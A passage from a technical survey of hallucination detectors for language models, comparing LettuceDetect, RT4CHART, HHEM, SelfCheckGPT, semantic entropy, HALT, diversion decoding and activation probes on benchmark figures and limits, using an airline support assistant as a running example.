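LettuceDetect's F1 of 79% across all three tasks overstates how well it would work for the airline. Errors appear in 69% of business descriptions, compared with about 30% of answers in the other tasks, and a higher error rate makes a high F1 easier to reach. On the full dataset, a rule that flagged every business description and nothing else would have an F1 of 61%. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that differences like this can let a detector learn features of the task instead of signs of error. An airline's assistant mostly answers questions, and on that task LettuceDetect misses a quarter of the flawed answers and a third of its flags are wrong.

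The labels also miss many errors. A later review of 408 answers, released as RAGTruth++, raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, then relabelled the test set more broadly and found about 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original annotators. On the new labels, the older detectors rarely raise false alarms but miss a large share of the errors:

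| Detector | Precision, RAGTruth++ | Recall, RAGTruth++ | Precision, broader relabelling | Recall, broader relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 92% | 23% | 91% | 55% |
| Vectara's commercial service | 100% | 27% | 89% | 61% |
| RT4CHART | 85% | 72% | 78% | 92% |

LettuceDetect probably learned to ignore the kinds of error that the original annotators overlooked. The broader relabelling may favor RT4CHART, the researchers' own system, because a language model chose the answers for them to review and RT4CHART also relies on a language model. But RT4CHART has a similar lead in recall on RAGTruth++, where two annotators reviewed the answers independently.

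### Newer detectors

RT4CHART follows the claim-by-claim steps but uses a general language model (GPT-4o mini in the main tests) as the checker. It divides the source into overlapping chunks of 25 sentences, checks each claim against each chunk, and labels the claim as entailed, contradicted or absent. It labels a claim contradicted if any chunk contradicts it, even if other chunks support it. The model then checks each claim again against the full source and returns the sentences behind its verdict for a reviewer to read. Five claims and three chunks take 20 checks, 15 against the chunks and five against the full source, whereas LettuceDetect needs a single pass.

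Vectara sells its newer model, HHEM-2.3, only through its own platform. In Vectara's own comparison, published in *Hallucination Detection*, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 76% of the flawed summaries in RAGTruth at every source length, while the open version never caught more than 38%.

LettuceDetect now covers seven languages and comes in smaller sizes. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) used LettuceDetect's software to train new detectors and added Danish and Icelandic.

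Companies that run their own model can use *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026), which measures how strongly the retrieved documents influenced each token. It also counts influence that reaches a token through the earlier words of the answer. Without this, the method would flag too many correct words, because once the assistant has copied "bereavement fare" from the page, it can repeat the phrase from its own answer without drawing on the page again.

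None of these newer systems is clearly the best overall, because their developers used different models and tests. Test sets with planted errors also make comparison harder. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model as a detector. Its F1 was 99.6% on HaluEval, where a language model wrote wrong answers on request, but only 67% on RAGTruth's questions, where the errors arose naturally.

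### Long documents, scattered evidence and arithmetic

Detectors tend to do worse as the source gets longer. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TRIVIA+ with sources of up to 94,000 characters, whereas those for RAGTruth's questions stop at about 2,800. All six detectors they compared by length did worse on long sources:

| Detector | F1, under 1,000 characters | F1, 1,000 to 5,000 | F1, over 5,000 |
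|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| General language model as judge | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Some of the drop could reflect a different share of flawed answers among the long examples, since F1 depends on that share. People also found the task hard. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time.

In Vectara's own tests, when sources exceeded 4,608 characters, the balanced accuracy of HHEM-2.1-Open fell from 72% to 63% on one set of dialogue summaries but rose from 63% to 79% on another. The difficulty of a source therefore depends on more than its length, and an airline with long policy pages should test a detector on them.

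Splitting a long source into passages helps the classifier but can separate facts that belong together. Yu and colleagues give the example of a free-trial policy in which one sentence limits the promotional extension to the free-trial plan, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third allows one extension of seven days. An answer that combines these rules correctly can look unsupported when compared with any one passage. MiniCheck has the same weakness because it assumes that a single document supports each claim, and its ten datasets don't include claims whose evidence is spread across several documents.

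RT4CHART's second check, against the full source, is meant to fix this, and it does so in the free-trial example. Overall, though, precision fell slightly on both sets of labels, while recall rose (from 66% to 72% on RAGTruth++). Accepting more correct claims should reduce false alarms and raise precision, so the second check seems to have helped mainly by catching errors that the first had accepted. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests its detector more directly on scattered evidence, using HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

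Answers that require a calculation are also hard to check. Suppose the airline keeps 15% of the fare when a passenger cancels, and someone who paid $400 asks how much they will get back. The correct answer is $340, but the policy page contains neither that number nor a wrong answer such as $360, so the detector has to calculate the refund to tell them apart. It also needs the question, because the page doesn't contain the $400 fare. LettuceDetect takes the question as an input, but HHEM and MiniCheck receive it only if the application adds it to the source.

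Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, found that the detector LettuceDetect had an AUROC of 0.83 on RAGTruth, but its output was nearly the same for every answer to the mathematical problems. The test was outside its intended use because these problems had no source documents like those it was trained on. The result still suggests that a company should calculate refunds in ordinary code and not rely on such a detector to catch mistakes in the amounts.

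### When the source or the search is at fault

A better classifier could fix many of the errors above, but not those that come from a wrong source. Given the source "The capital of France is Berlin", HHEM scores the claim that the capital is Paris at 0.01. HHEM is designed to check claims against the source, so it should also accept an answer that repeats the airline's outdated 48-hour cancellation rule.

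If the search fetches both the old page and its replacement, which allows only 24 hours, the result depends on how the detector handles conflicting sources. A detector that keeps the highest score for each claim accepts either figure, because a page supports each one. RT4CHART would flag either figure, including the correct one, because its rule is that a contradiction overrides support. Flagging is safer and would alert the airline to the conflict, but the lasting fix is to delete the old page.

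The search component can also miss the page that matters. Suppose the airline's general refund page promises 80% of the fare to passengers who cancel before departure, and a separate page excludes basic fares. A passenger with a basic fare asks for a refund:

| Pages the search found | Assistant's answer | Do they support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pages | You can't get a refund | Yes | Yes |
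| General page only | You will get 80% back | Yes | No |
| General page only | You can't get a refund | No | Yes |
| Neither page | You will get half back | No | No |

The detector passes the second answer, which is wrong, and flags the third, which is right. The assistant might have learned the rule in the third answer during fine-tuning. The detector correctly classified every answer as supported or unsupported by the source documents, so changing its threshold would not reliably separate the true answers from the false ones. A relevance check like the one AWS sells would not catch the second answer either, because that answer addresses the passenger's question.

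One remedy is to search again after the assistant has answered, using each claim as the query. Some datasets in MiniCheck's benchmark pair claims with documents this way. A search for "80% refund on a basic fare" is more likely to find the exclusion than the passenger's original question was, though it could return the general page again. The application should also record the pages used for each answer. If a reviewer finds that the right page was missing, the team needs to fix the search, and retraining the model or the detector would not help.

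Niu and colleagues labeled true but unsupported statements, like the earlier remark about Toronto's time zone, as hallucinations. Their examples include naming a local officer whom the article did not name and claiming without any basis that a restaurant takes credit cards. They reasoned that models often get such details wrong, partly because what they learned in training may be out of date. They also marked possibly true statements separately so that others could treat them differently. An airline could use those marks to train a more tolerant detector for general travel advice and keep the strict one for fares and refunds.

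## Token probabilities and disagreement between repeated answers

An assistant sometimes has to answer when the search finds nothing useful, and many applications have no source documents at all. In either case, a detector can look for signs that the model was guessing, such as low probabilities for the tokens it wrote or different answers when the application repeats the question.

### Average log-probability and entropy

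The simplest detectors use the token probabilities that the model already computes. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain the idea with two prompts in *SelfCheckGPT*. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably give "footballer" a high probability, because its training text mentions Messi often. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so whichever one the model outputs could easily be wrong.

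For a sentence of J tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_J, two common scores are:

average = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_J) / J

maximum = the largest −ln p in the sentence

A third score, entropy, uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written at a position, not only the one it wrote:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

All three measures rise as the model becomes less certain. Manakul and colleagues tested them on 238 biographies written by GPT-3. Annotators had found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Using the average log-probability to detect these sentences gave an area under the precision–recall curve of 83.2, compared with 73.0 for random guessing.

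These scores don't distinguish uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about wording. Suppose an eight-token answer has seven tokens with a probability of 0.9 and one with 0.45. The average score is 0.19 and the maximum is 0.80. If the low-probability token is "90", and "30" has most of the remaining probability, the model may well have the deadline wrong. If the token is instead "claim" and the likely alternative is "request", both scores are unchanged, but the choice makes no difference to the passenger. Averaging also hides a single low-probability token in a long answer, just as it hides a single unsupported claim.

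The application also needs access to the probabilities. ChatGPT did not provide them when Manakul and colleagues wrote in 2023. GPT-4 did not either when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time their paper appeared in 2024. According to Shapiro and colleagues, most modern interfaces return them for up to about 20 candidate tokens at each position. Because access can change even for the same model, a company should check its provider's current documentation before choosing a detector of this kind. It could instead use the probabilities that an open model assigns to the answer, but this worked noticeably worse in the GPT-3 test.

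### HALT

HALT, which Shapiro and colleagues released in February 2026, uses the pattern of token probabilities across the whole answer. At each position, it takes the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 alternatives, plus five summary figures such as the entropy of the alternatives. A small neural network with 5 million parameters processes this sequence in both directions. It then averages only the 15% of positions with the strongest internal signal, so that brief uncertainty around one invented name isn't averaged out in a long answer.

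Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labeled responses and tested it on ten kinds of task. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 for flawed answers and the F1 for correct ones:

| Detector | All answers | Average of ten tasks | Questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | 67.0 | 63.0 | 74.1 | 72.7 |
| Text classifier trained on the same data | 61.9 | 55.9 | 71.0 | 54.1 |
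| LettuceDetect | 64.0 | 48.5 | 77.3 | 41.8 |
| Average token probability | 34.0 | 34.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 |

A detector that gives every answer the same verdict scores about 33 on the full test, so the average token probability was almost useless when all the tasks shared one threshold. HALT's lead over the text classifier suggests that the probabilities contain information about errors that the text does not.

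However, the main test doesn't show how well HALT detects a model's uncertainty about its own answers. The responses came from many different sources. The researchers fed them through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the probability it would have given to each token. In a smaller test, Llama wrote the answers itself. The table shows the AUROC on two sets of questions (SQuAD and CoQA) and one of news summaries (XSum), alongside two methods that compare repeated answers:

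| Detector | SQuAD | CoQA | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

The figures for the other two methods come from a different paper, so the conditions may not match exactly. Still, the detectors' ranking changes so much between datasets that a company would have to test them on its own questions.

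HALT also works only with the model it was trained for. When Shapiro and colleagues tested the Llama version on probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, its score fell from 67 to 54, not far above the 51 they give for random guessing. A company that changes models therefore has to retrain the detector, which takes 10 to 25 minutes on one GPU. The company can reuse its labeled answers by running them through the new model.

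### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for models that return only text. If a model has learned a fact, its answers should mostly agree on it, whereas invented details should vary. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers at temperature zero.
2. It answers the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1.
3. The software compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 samples.
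4. It averages the results into a score for the sentence, where higher means more suspect.

SelfCheckGPT tests five ways of comparing a sample with the sentence. One uses an entailment classifier to estimate the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence. Another asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence, counts "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, and averages the results over all the samples. If the airline's assistant says that passengers have 90 days to claim and only 6 of the 20 samples support this, the sentence scores 14/20, or 0.70. SelfCheckGPT detected the false sentences in the GPT-3 biographies considerably better than token probabilities did.

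### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues combined repeated sampling with entropy in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Their method, semantic entropy, measures how widely the answers differ in meaning:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Calculate p, the share of the answers in each group.
4. Compute H = −Σ p ln p over the groups.

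Each answer has to entail the other. "You can claim within 90 days if you send a death certificate" and "You can claim within 90 days" are different rules, although a classifier might accept that one follows from the other. The classifier also needs the question as input. "Paris" alone doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

The original version weights the groups by the model's token probabilities. The version above only counts answers, so it works without access to probabilities, and it performed about as well.

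Suppose a passenger asks the airline's assistant how long they have to cancel free of charge, and the application samples ten answers:

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 48 hours | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Free cancellation is not available | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

H is about 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing, and 2.30 (ln 10) if each meant something different. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "24 hours" would also score 2.30.

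The result describes the question, not the particular answer the passenger received. With a threshold of 0.5, the application would flag both "24 hours" and "48 hours". A score like SelfCheckGPT's would separate them, because three of the ten samples disagree with the first answer and eight with the second.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. Some of the remaining mistakes came from how the software grouped answers. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched.

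Long answers need an extra step, because two samples may cover different subjects without disagreeing. For biographies by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into claims and had a language model write questions for each claim that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the software compared those answers with the claim.

Later papers report much weaker results for semantic entropy on other tests. *BEACON* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, reports an AUROC of 0.60 on the benchmark it uses. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A misconception that was widespread in the training text can produce the same wrong answer every time.

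### Errors that every answer repeats

Suppose the airline fine-tuned its assistant on examples that gave the old 48-hour cancellation rule. The application samples ten answers, and all ten say "48 hours". There is only one group, with p = 1, so

H = −1 × ln 1 = 0

Disagreement between repeated answers can reveal that a model is guessing, but not that it has learned a falsehood well. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the disagreement score is the lowest possible and the detector passes the answer. This can happen even when the model isn't completely certain. If it gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, ten samples will all agree in about 90% of cases, compared with about 3% if it gives the wrong answer 70% of the time.

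Farquhar and colleagues say they aim to detect only confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They exclude consistent errors learned from training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much such errors matter to a detector. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the answer at temperature zero. The table shows the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions:

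| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on these errors, because the researchers selected ones that the model repeated consistently across answers. Its detection score can even fall below 0.5, since some correct answers vary more than these errors do. But token probabilities also did much worse on these errors, even though the researchers did not use token probabilities to select them.

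The paper shows how common the errors are only in charts, which indicate that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors. A second model may help to find them, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

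The share of errors that disagreement can reveal also depends on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 older models multiple-choice questions and varied the prompts, for example by shuffling the options. On TruthfulQA, most errors stayed the same. On Med-HALT, a medical test, most of the larger models changed their answers to at least half the questions. On one question, about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B gave different answers when the options were reordered, while its instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A disagreement detector could catch the first model's error but would probably miss the second's.

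Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. Their results mostly support this, but on a test based on Wikipedia, their version of SelfCheckGPT separated right answers from wrong ones (p = 0.001) more clearly than consistent answers from inconsistent ones (p = 0.058).

Reasoning can make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and sampled eight answers to each problem. The table shows the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

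| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Science with four options (GPQA-Diamond) | 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Science with four options (GPQA-Diamond) | 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The probability rose in all ten comparisons across five tests. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, so a user may still be better off with it. But when a model using reasoning makes an error, repeated samples are less likely to expose it.

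Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its repeated answers agreed. That figure is uncertain because students ran the tests without recording the exact model version. Some of the agreement came from the position of the answer options. Shuffling them cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

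No published study seems to measure how often models repeat falsehoods they learned in fine-tuning. Related studies suggest that fine-tuned models can be too certain. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the base model Pythia 7B with Dolly v2 7B, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The average entropy of the answers fell from 1.32 to 0.92, while the calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.13 to 0.36. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found lower token-level uncertainty after instruction tuning in nearly all the models it tested.

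Fine-tuning's effect on disagreement is less clear. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), supervised fine-tuning tended to make probability-based scores overconfident and consistency-based scores underconfident. A disagreement detector might therefore raise more false alarms after fine-tuning and still miss errors the model repeats. The airline could measure these repeated errors by asking the fine-tuned model about rules that have changed since training and counting how often all ten answers give the old rule.

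When Ganesh and colleagues added retrieval, the models made fewer errors overall, and many previously consistent errors became inconsistent, largely because different wordings of a question led the search to different documents. A detector that rewords the question and repeats the search may therefore find errors that it would miss by sampling ten answers from the same page.

Once a model has invented a claim, the later text also builds on it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that in runs of unsupported claims by four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on later claims than on the first. If the airline's assistant has already said that passengers can apply after travel, it may describe a nonexistent form with little variation between repeated answers. A detector should therefore score each claim separately instead of averaging the scores.

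### Diversion decoding

Sampling ten or twenty extra answers takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding* (Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that needs less. It generates one answer at temperature zero, then asks the question again and blocks the model whenever it starts to give the same answer. The harder it is to get a different answer, the more confident the model probably was in the first one.

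In the paper's first example, the model is asked for the capital of France. When it is blocked from writing "Paris", it keeps giving the same answer in other forms, including "Par-ee". In the second, the model names Mississippi as the last US state to allow alcohol again after Prohibition, but switches to Utah after two rejections.

At each step, the software takes the most likely next token, completes the word and compares the text with the first answer. If the two are too similar, it tries the next most likely token. A small classifier then uses six measurements, including the number of rejected tokens and their probabilities, to predict whether the first answer was wrong.

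Abdeen and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,300 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested it on 3,600 others:

| Method | AUROC, Llama 2 7B | AUROC, Llama 2 13B | Total tokens relative to the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion decoding | 0.747 | 0.785 | 3.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.721 | 10 |
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.670 | 0.701 | 1 |

The comparison favors diversion decoding, because its classifier was trained on TriviaQA questions, while semantic entropy needs no training. The test also used old models and short factual answers, and counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference. It is unknown whether the advantage would hold for questions about refund rules. Diversion decoding also needs control over each token, so it suits companies that run their own model. It should also have trouble with consistent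 errors, because a model that has learned the 48-hour rule well will be hard to divert to any other figure.

### Prediction from embeddings

*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, May 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of one answer. A separate embedding model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning in context. The method then treats the answer as a path from one vector to the next.

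The researchers fit two linear models to labeled examples. One learns to predict the next vector in correct answers, and the other learns to do so in hallucinated ones. For a new answer, the software compares their prediction errors:

score = error of the hallucination model − error of the correct-answer model

A negative score means that the hallucination model predicted the path better, which suggests that the answer is wrong. Wilson and Akrout tried five embedding models with 30 million to 8 billion parameters:

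| Test set | Examples for fitting | Examples for testing | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval summaries | 2,000 | 8,000 | 80–99% |
| FELM (science, mathematics and other subjects) | 746 | 100 | 64–68% |
| GPT-3 biographies | 206 | 32 | 65–69% |

The 99% accuracy on HaluEval is a poor guide to live performance because the benchmark uses planted errors. The same embedding model reached 68% on FELM and 66% on the biographies. Wilson and Akrout also report each accuracy at the threshold that maximizes it, but a company has to choose its threshold in advance.

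On the biographies, Wilson and Akrout's method scored 83.4 on average for detecting false sentences, compared with 82.0 for SelfCheckGPT. But in Manakul and colleagues' paper, token probabilities scored 83.2 and SelfCheckGPT scored higher than that. Wilson and Akrout therefore seem to have used one of the weaker versions of SelfCheckGPT, though they don't say which.

The method also has no obvious way to distinguish a true deadline from a false one. "You can cancel within 24 hours" and "You can cancel within 48 hours" differ by only one number, and the detector receives neither the policy page nor the model's probabilities. It may work better on long answers, where it has more text to compare. With the smallest embedding model, balanced accuracy on HaluEval was 80% for all summaries and 93% for those of at least 150 tokens.

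### Extra calls and delay

The methods differ widely in how much extra text the main model has to generate:

| Method | Extra text from the main model | Other work for each answer | What the application needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | None | Simple arithmetic | Token probabilities |
| HALT | None | A network with 5 million parameters | The top 20 token probabilities |
| SelfCheckGPT | 20 answers | 20 comparisons per sentence | Text only |
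| Semantic entropy | 10 answers | 18 to 90 entailment checks | Text only, in the counting version |
| Diversion decoding | About 2.6 times the first answer | Similarity checks on candidate words | Control over each token |
| Prediction from embeddings | None | An embedding model | Text only |

Semantic entropy compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions, so the number of checks depends on how much the answers agree. Ten answers that all agree take nine comparisons, or 18 checks. Ten that all differ take 45 comparisons and up to 90 checks.

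At 100,000 answers a month and 150 tokens per answer, semantic entropy would add 150 million generated tokens and diversion decoding about 39 million. Diversion decoding could still cause the longer delay. With semantic entropy, an application can request all ten samples at once, even while the model is writing the first answer, so the passenger may wait only for the slowest sample and the entailment checks. Diversion decoding can't start until the first answer is complete, and then has to generate the second one word by word. Abdeen and colleagues don't report its delay in seconds, so a company with a strict time limit would have to measure it.

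## Reading likely errors from a model's internal activations

Before a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, it computes thousands of other numbers, called activations. Some of these carry information about likely errors that the final probabilities lack. A probe is a small classifier that predicts errors from the activations. It adds almost no delay, but it needs access to the model's internals and may stop working when the model changes.

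### How a probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, adds the results of its own calculations and passes the new list to the next layer. This new list is the token's activation at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

A team can build a probe in five steps:

1. Put a few thousand questions to the model and save its answers.
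2. Label each answer true or false.
3. Record the activation at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the answer.
4. Fit a logistic classifier that predicts the labels from the activations.
5. Repeat this for other layers, and keep the one that works best on a separate set of answers.

The classifier has one weight for each number in the activation, plus an offset:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

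Here h is the activation, w the weights, b the offset and p the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. The term w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. Fitting changes only w and b, not the language model.

Suppose an activation had three numbers, (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), with weights of (1.5, −1.0, 0.4) and an offset of −1.0. The sum is 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.2 − 1.0 = 1.6, which gives a p of 0.83. The model already computes h at runtime, so a probe on Llama 3.1 8B adds about 4,000 multiplications to the model's roughly 8 billion for each token.

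### Invented details in long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token of a long answer as the model writes it. They targeted invented names, dates, citations and similar details because these occupy specific tokens, whereas a whole claim may only become clear at the end of a sentence.

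Claude 4 Sonnet produced the labels by searching the web for each detail and marking it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In texts with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Most of the testing used the same kind of label, so the scores for long answers partly measure agreement with Claude.

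A labeled phrase is often longer than the error in it. For example, only the last digits of "born in 2002" may be wrong. Training therefore starts by pushing the score of every token in a phrase towards the phrase's label, then gradually shifts the emphasis to the highest-scoring token. At runtime, the phrase's score is also that of its highest-scoring token.

The researchers built a second version that also trains LoRA matrices inside the model. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, with semantic entropy for comparison:

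| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Errors the LoRA probe catches at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The training data contained no examples from the medical or mathematical tests. The linear probe's lead was less consistent on Llama 3.1 8B, where simple token entropy beat it on trivia (0.94 against 0.92).

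Unlike a linear probe, a LoRA probe can change the model's answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, a penalty for differing from the original outputs kept this change very small, and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping Llama 3.3 70B whenever the probe scored a token above a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it improved the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They conclude the probes are not yet reliable enough for production.

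The focus on details also limits how much this method can help the airline. Even if the bereavement fare, the refund form and the 90-day deadline all exist, an answer can combine them into a rule the airline doesn't have.

### Risk estimates before the answer

A detector can also estimate the risk of hallucination from the question alone. In *DRIFT* (January 2026), Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues feed the question's activations from a middle layer into a small network with 3 to 37 million parameters. They argue that the last layers discard signs of uncertainty because the model doesn't need those signs to predict the next token. On one dataset, the AUROC for Qwen 2.5 7B peaked around layer 20 of 28.

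The network adds less than 0.1% of the computation for a single token and runs while the model starts its answer, so the user notices no delay when the risk is low. If the risk is high, the application can send the question to a stronger model or run a new search. DRIFT reports that the delay before this switch is shorter than the time needed to generate one token, but the user then has to wait for the stronger model or the search.

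A version that also reads the answer is more accurate. The AUROC for Qwen 2.5 7B was:

| Test | Semantic entropy | DRIFT, question only | DRIFT, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| WebQuestions | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Each score comes from the layer that worked best for that test, which may flatter the method. (The paper also reports that rejecting the riskiest 20% of trivia questions raises accuracy from 85.7% to 91.6%. Its own table of labels gives the model an accuracy of 56.7% on this dataset, so the size of the gain is unclear.)

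Bhatnagar and colleagues say that DRIFT can detect missing knowledge, but not reasoning mistakes or errors learned from false training data. In all their tests, the model answered from memory, so an airline whose assistant answers from policy pages would need to train the network on questions of that kind.

### Labels from an external checker

Some probes are trained to detect errors when a model answers from a source document. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) used an external checker to label the training answers, so that the probe would not need one at runtime. Llama 2 7B answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passages could not answer. Mistral 7B then judged whether the passage supported each answer.

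Five probes learned to predict these verdicts from the activations. On 5,000 held-out answers, the AUROC ranged from 0.74 for a probe that averages all the activations to 0.86 for one that processes the tokens within each layer and then compares the layers. Scoring an answer took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating the answer took 4.33 seconds. However, the better probes need activations for up to 96 tokens from all 32 layers, or about 12.6 million numbers per answer.

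The paper also describes labels based on matching words and similar meanings, but the main results use only Mistral's verdicts. The AUROC of 0.86 therefore measures how well the probe predicts a small judge model's verdicts, including the wrong ones. An airline could run a better checker overnight on old conversations and train a probe on the results. The evidence so far covers one model and one dataset.

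### A small open model as the reader

A company that uses a closed model can't record its activations, but it can give the finished text to a small open model and record that model's activations instead. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tested seven such open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each one processes the source, the question and the answer in a single pass, and a classifier uses 18 kinds of measurement to evaluate the answer. The most important measurement is how strongly each part of the model attends to the source.

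Singh and colleagues trained a general version of the classifier on 72,135 samples from five datasets and a specialist version on 10,563 examples from RAGTruth alone. On RAGTruth's test answers, the specialist's AUROC ranged from 0.814 to 0.837 across the seven readers, compared with 0.798 to 0.816 for the general version. The smallest reader scored within 0.012 of the best, so a company may gain little from using a larger one.

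The spread may be small because some of the measurements don't depend on the reader. These include the answer's length, its overlap with the source and a score from HHEM, Vectara's entailment classifier. Running HHEM also requires a second pass over the text.

The readers did worse on unfamiliar data. On a separate collection of fact-checking tests, their balanced accuracy was 67 to 70%, compared with 75% for the claim checker MiniCheck-FT5. The researchers attribute the drop to the length of the sources, which they had cut to 1,200 characters in training but averaged about 3,000 in the new tests. Six to nine of the measurements also reversed direction, so values that had indicated an error now indicated a correct answer.

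RAGTruth includes answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the method works on text from closed models. The paper also lists a separate score for each model that wrote answers, but these scores are of little use because the data had no record of which model wrote which answer and the researchers made up the groups.

### Uncertainty or features of the text

A proxy reader has no access to the writing model's uncertainty. If it can still find errors, an ordinary probe may also be relying on something other than its own model's uncertainty. Obeso and colleagues tested this by having each of five models read the others' answers. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the reading model's score on its own answers, which suggests that most of the signal doesn't depend on which model wrote the text.

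The signal could still include the reader's own knowledge. Two models trained on similar text will often lack the same facts, so a name unfamiliar to the reader is probably unfamiliar to the other model. Larger readers were better at finding errors, which fits this explanation.

The probe may instead be recognizing the type of question, which is less useful. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can score well by recognizing history questions. It can also learn that a guess is more likely to be right on a two-option question than on an open one. Some datasets list only one of several correct answers, which makes errors look more common in certain subjects.

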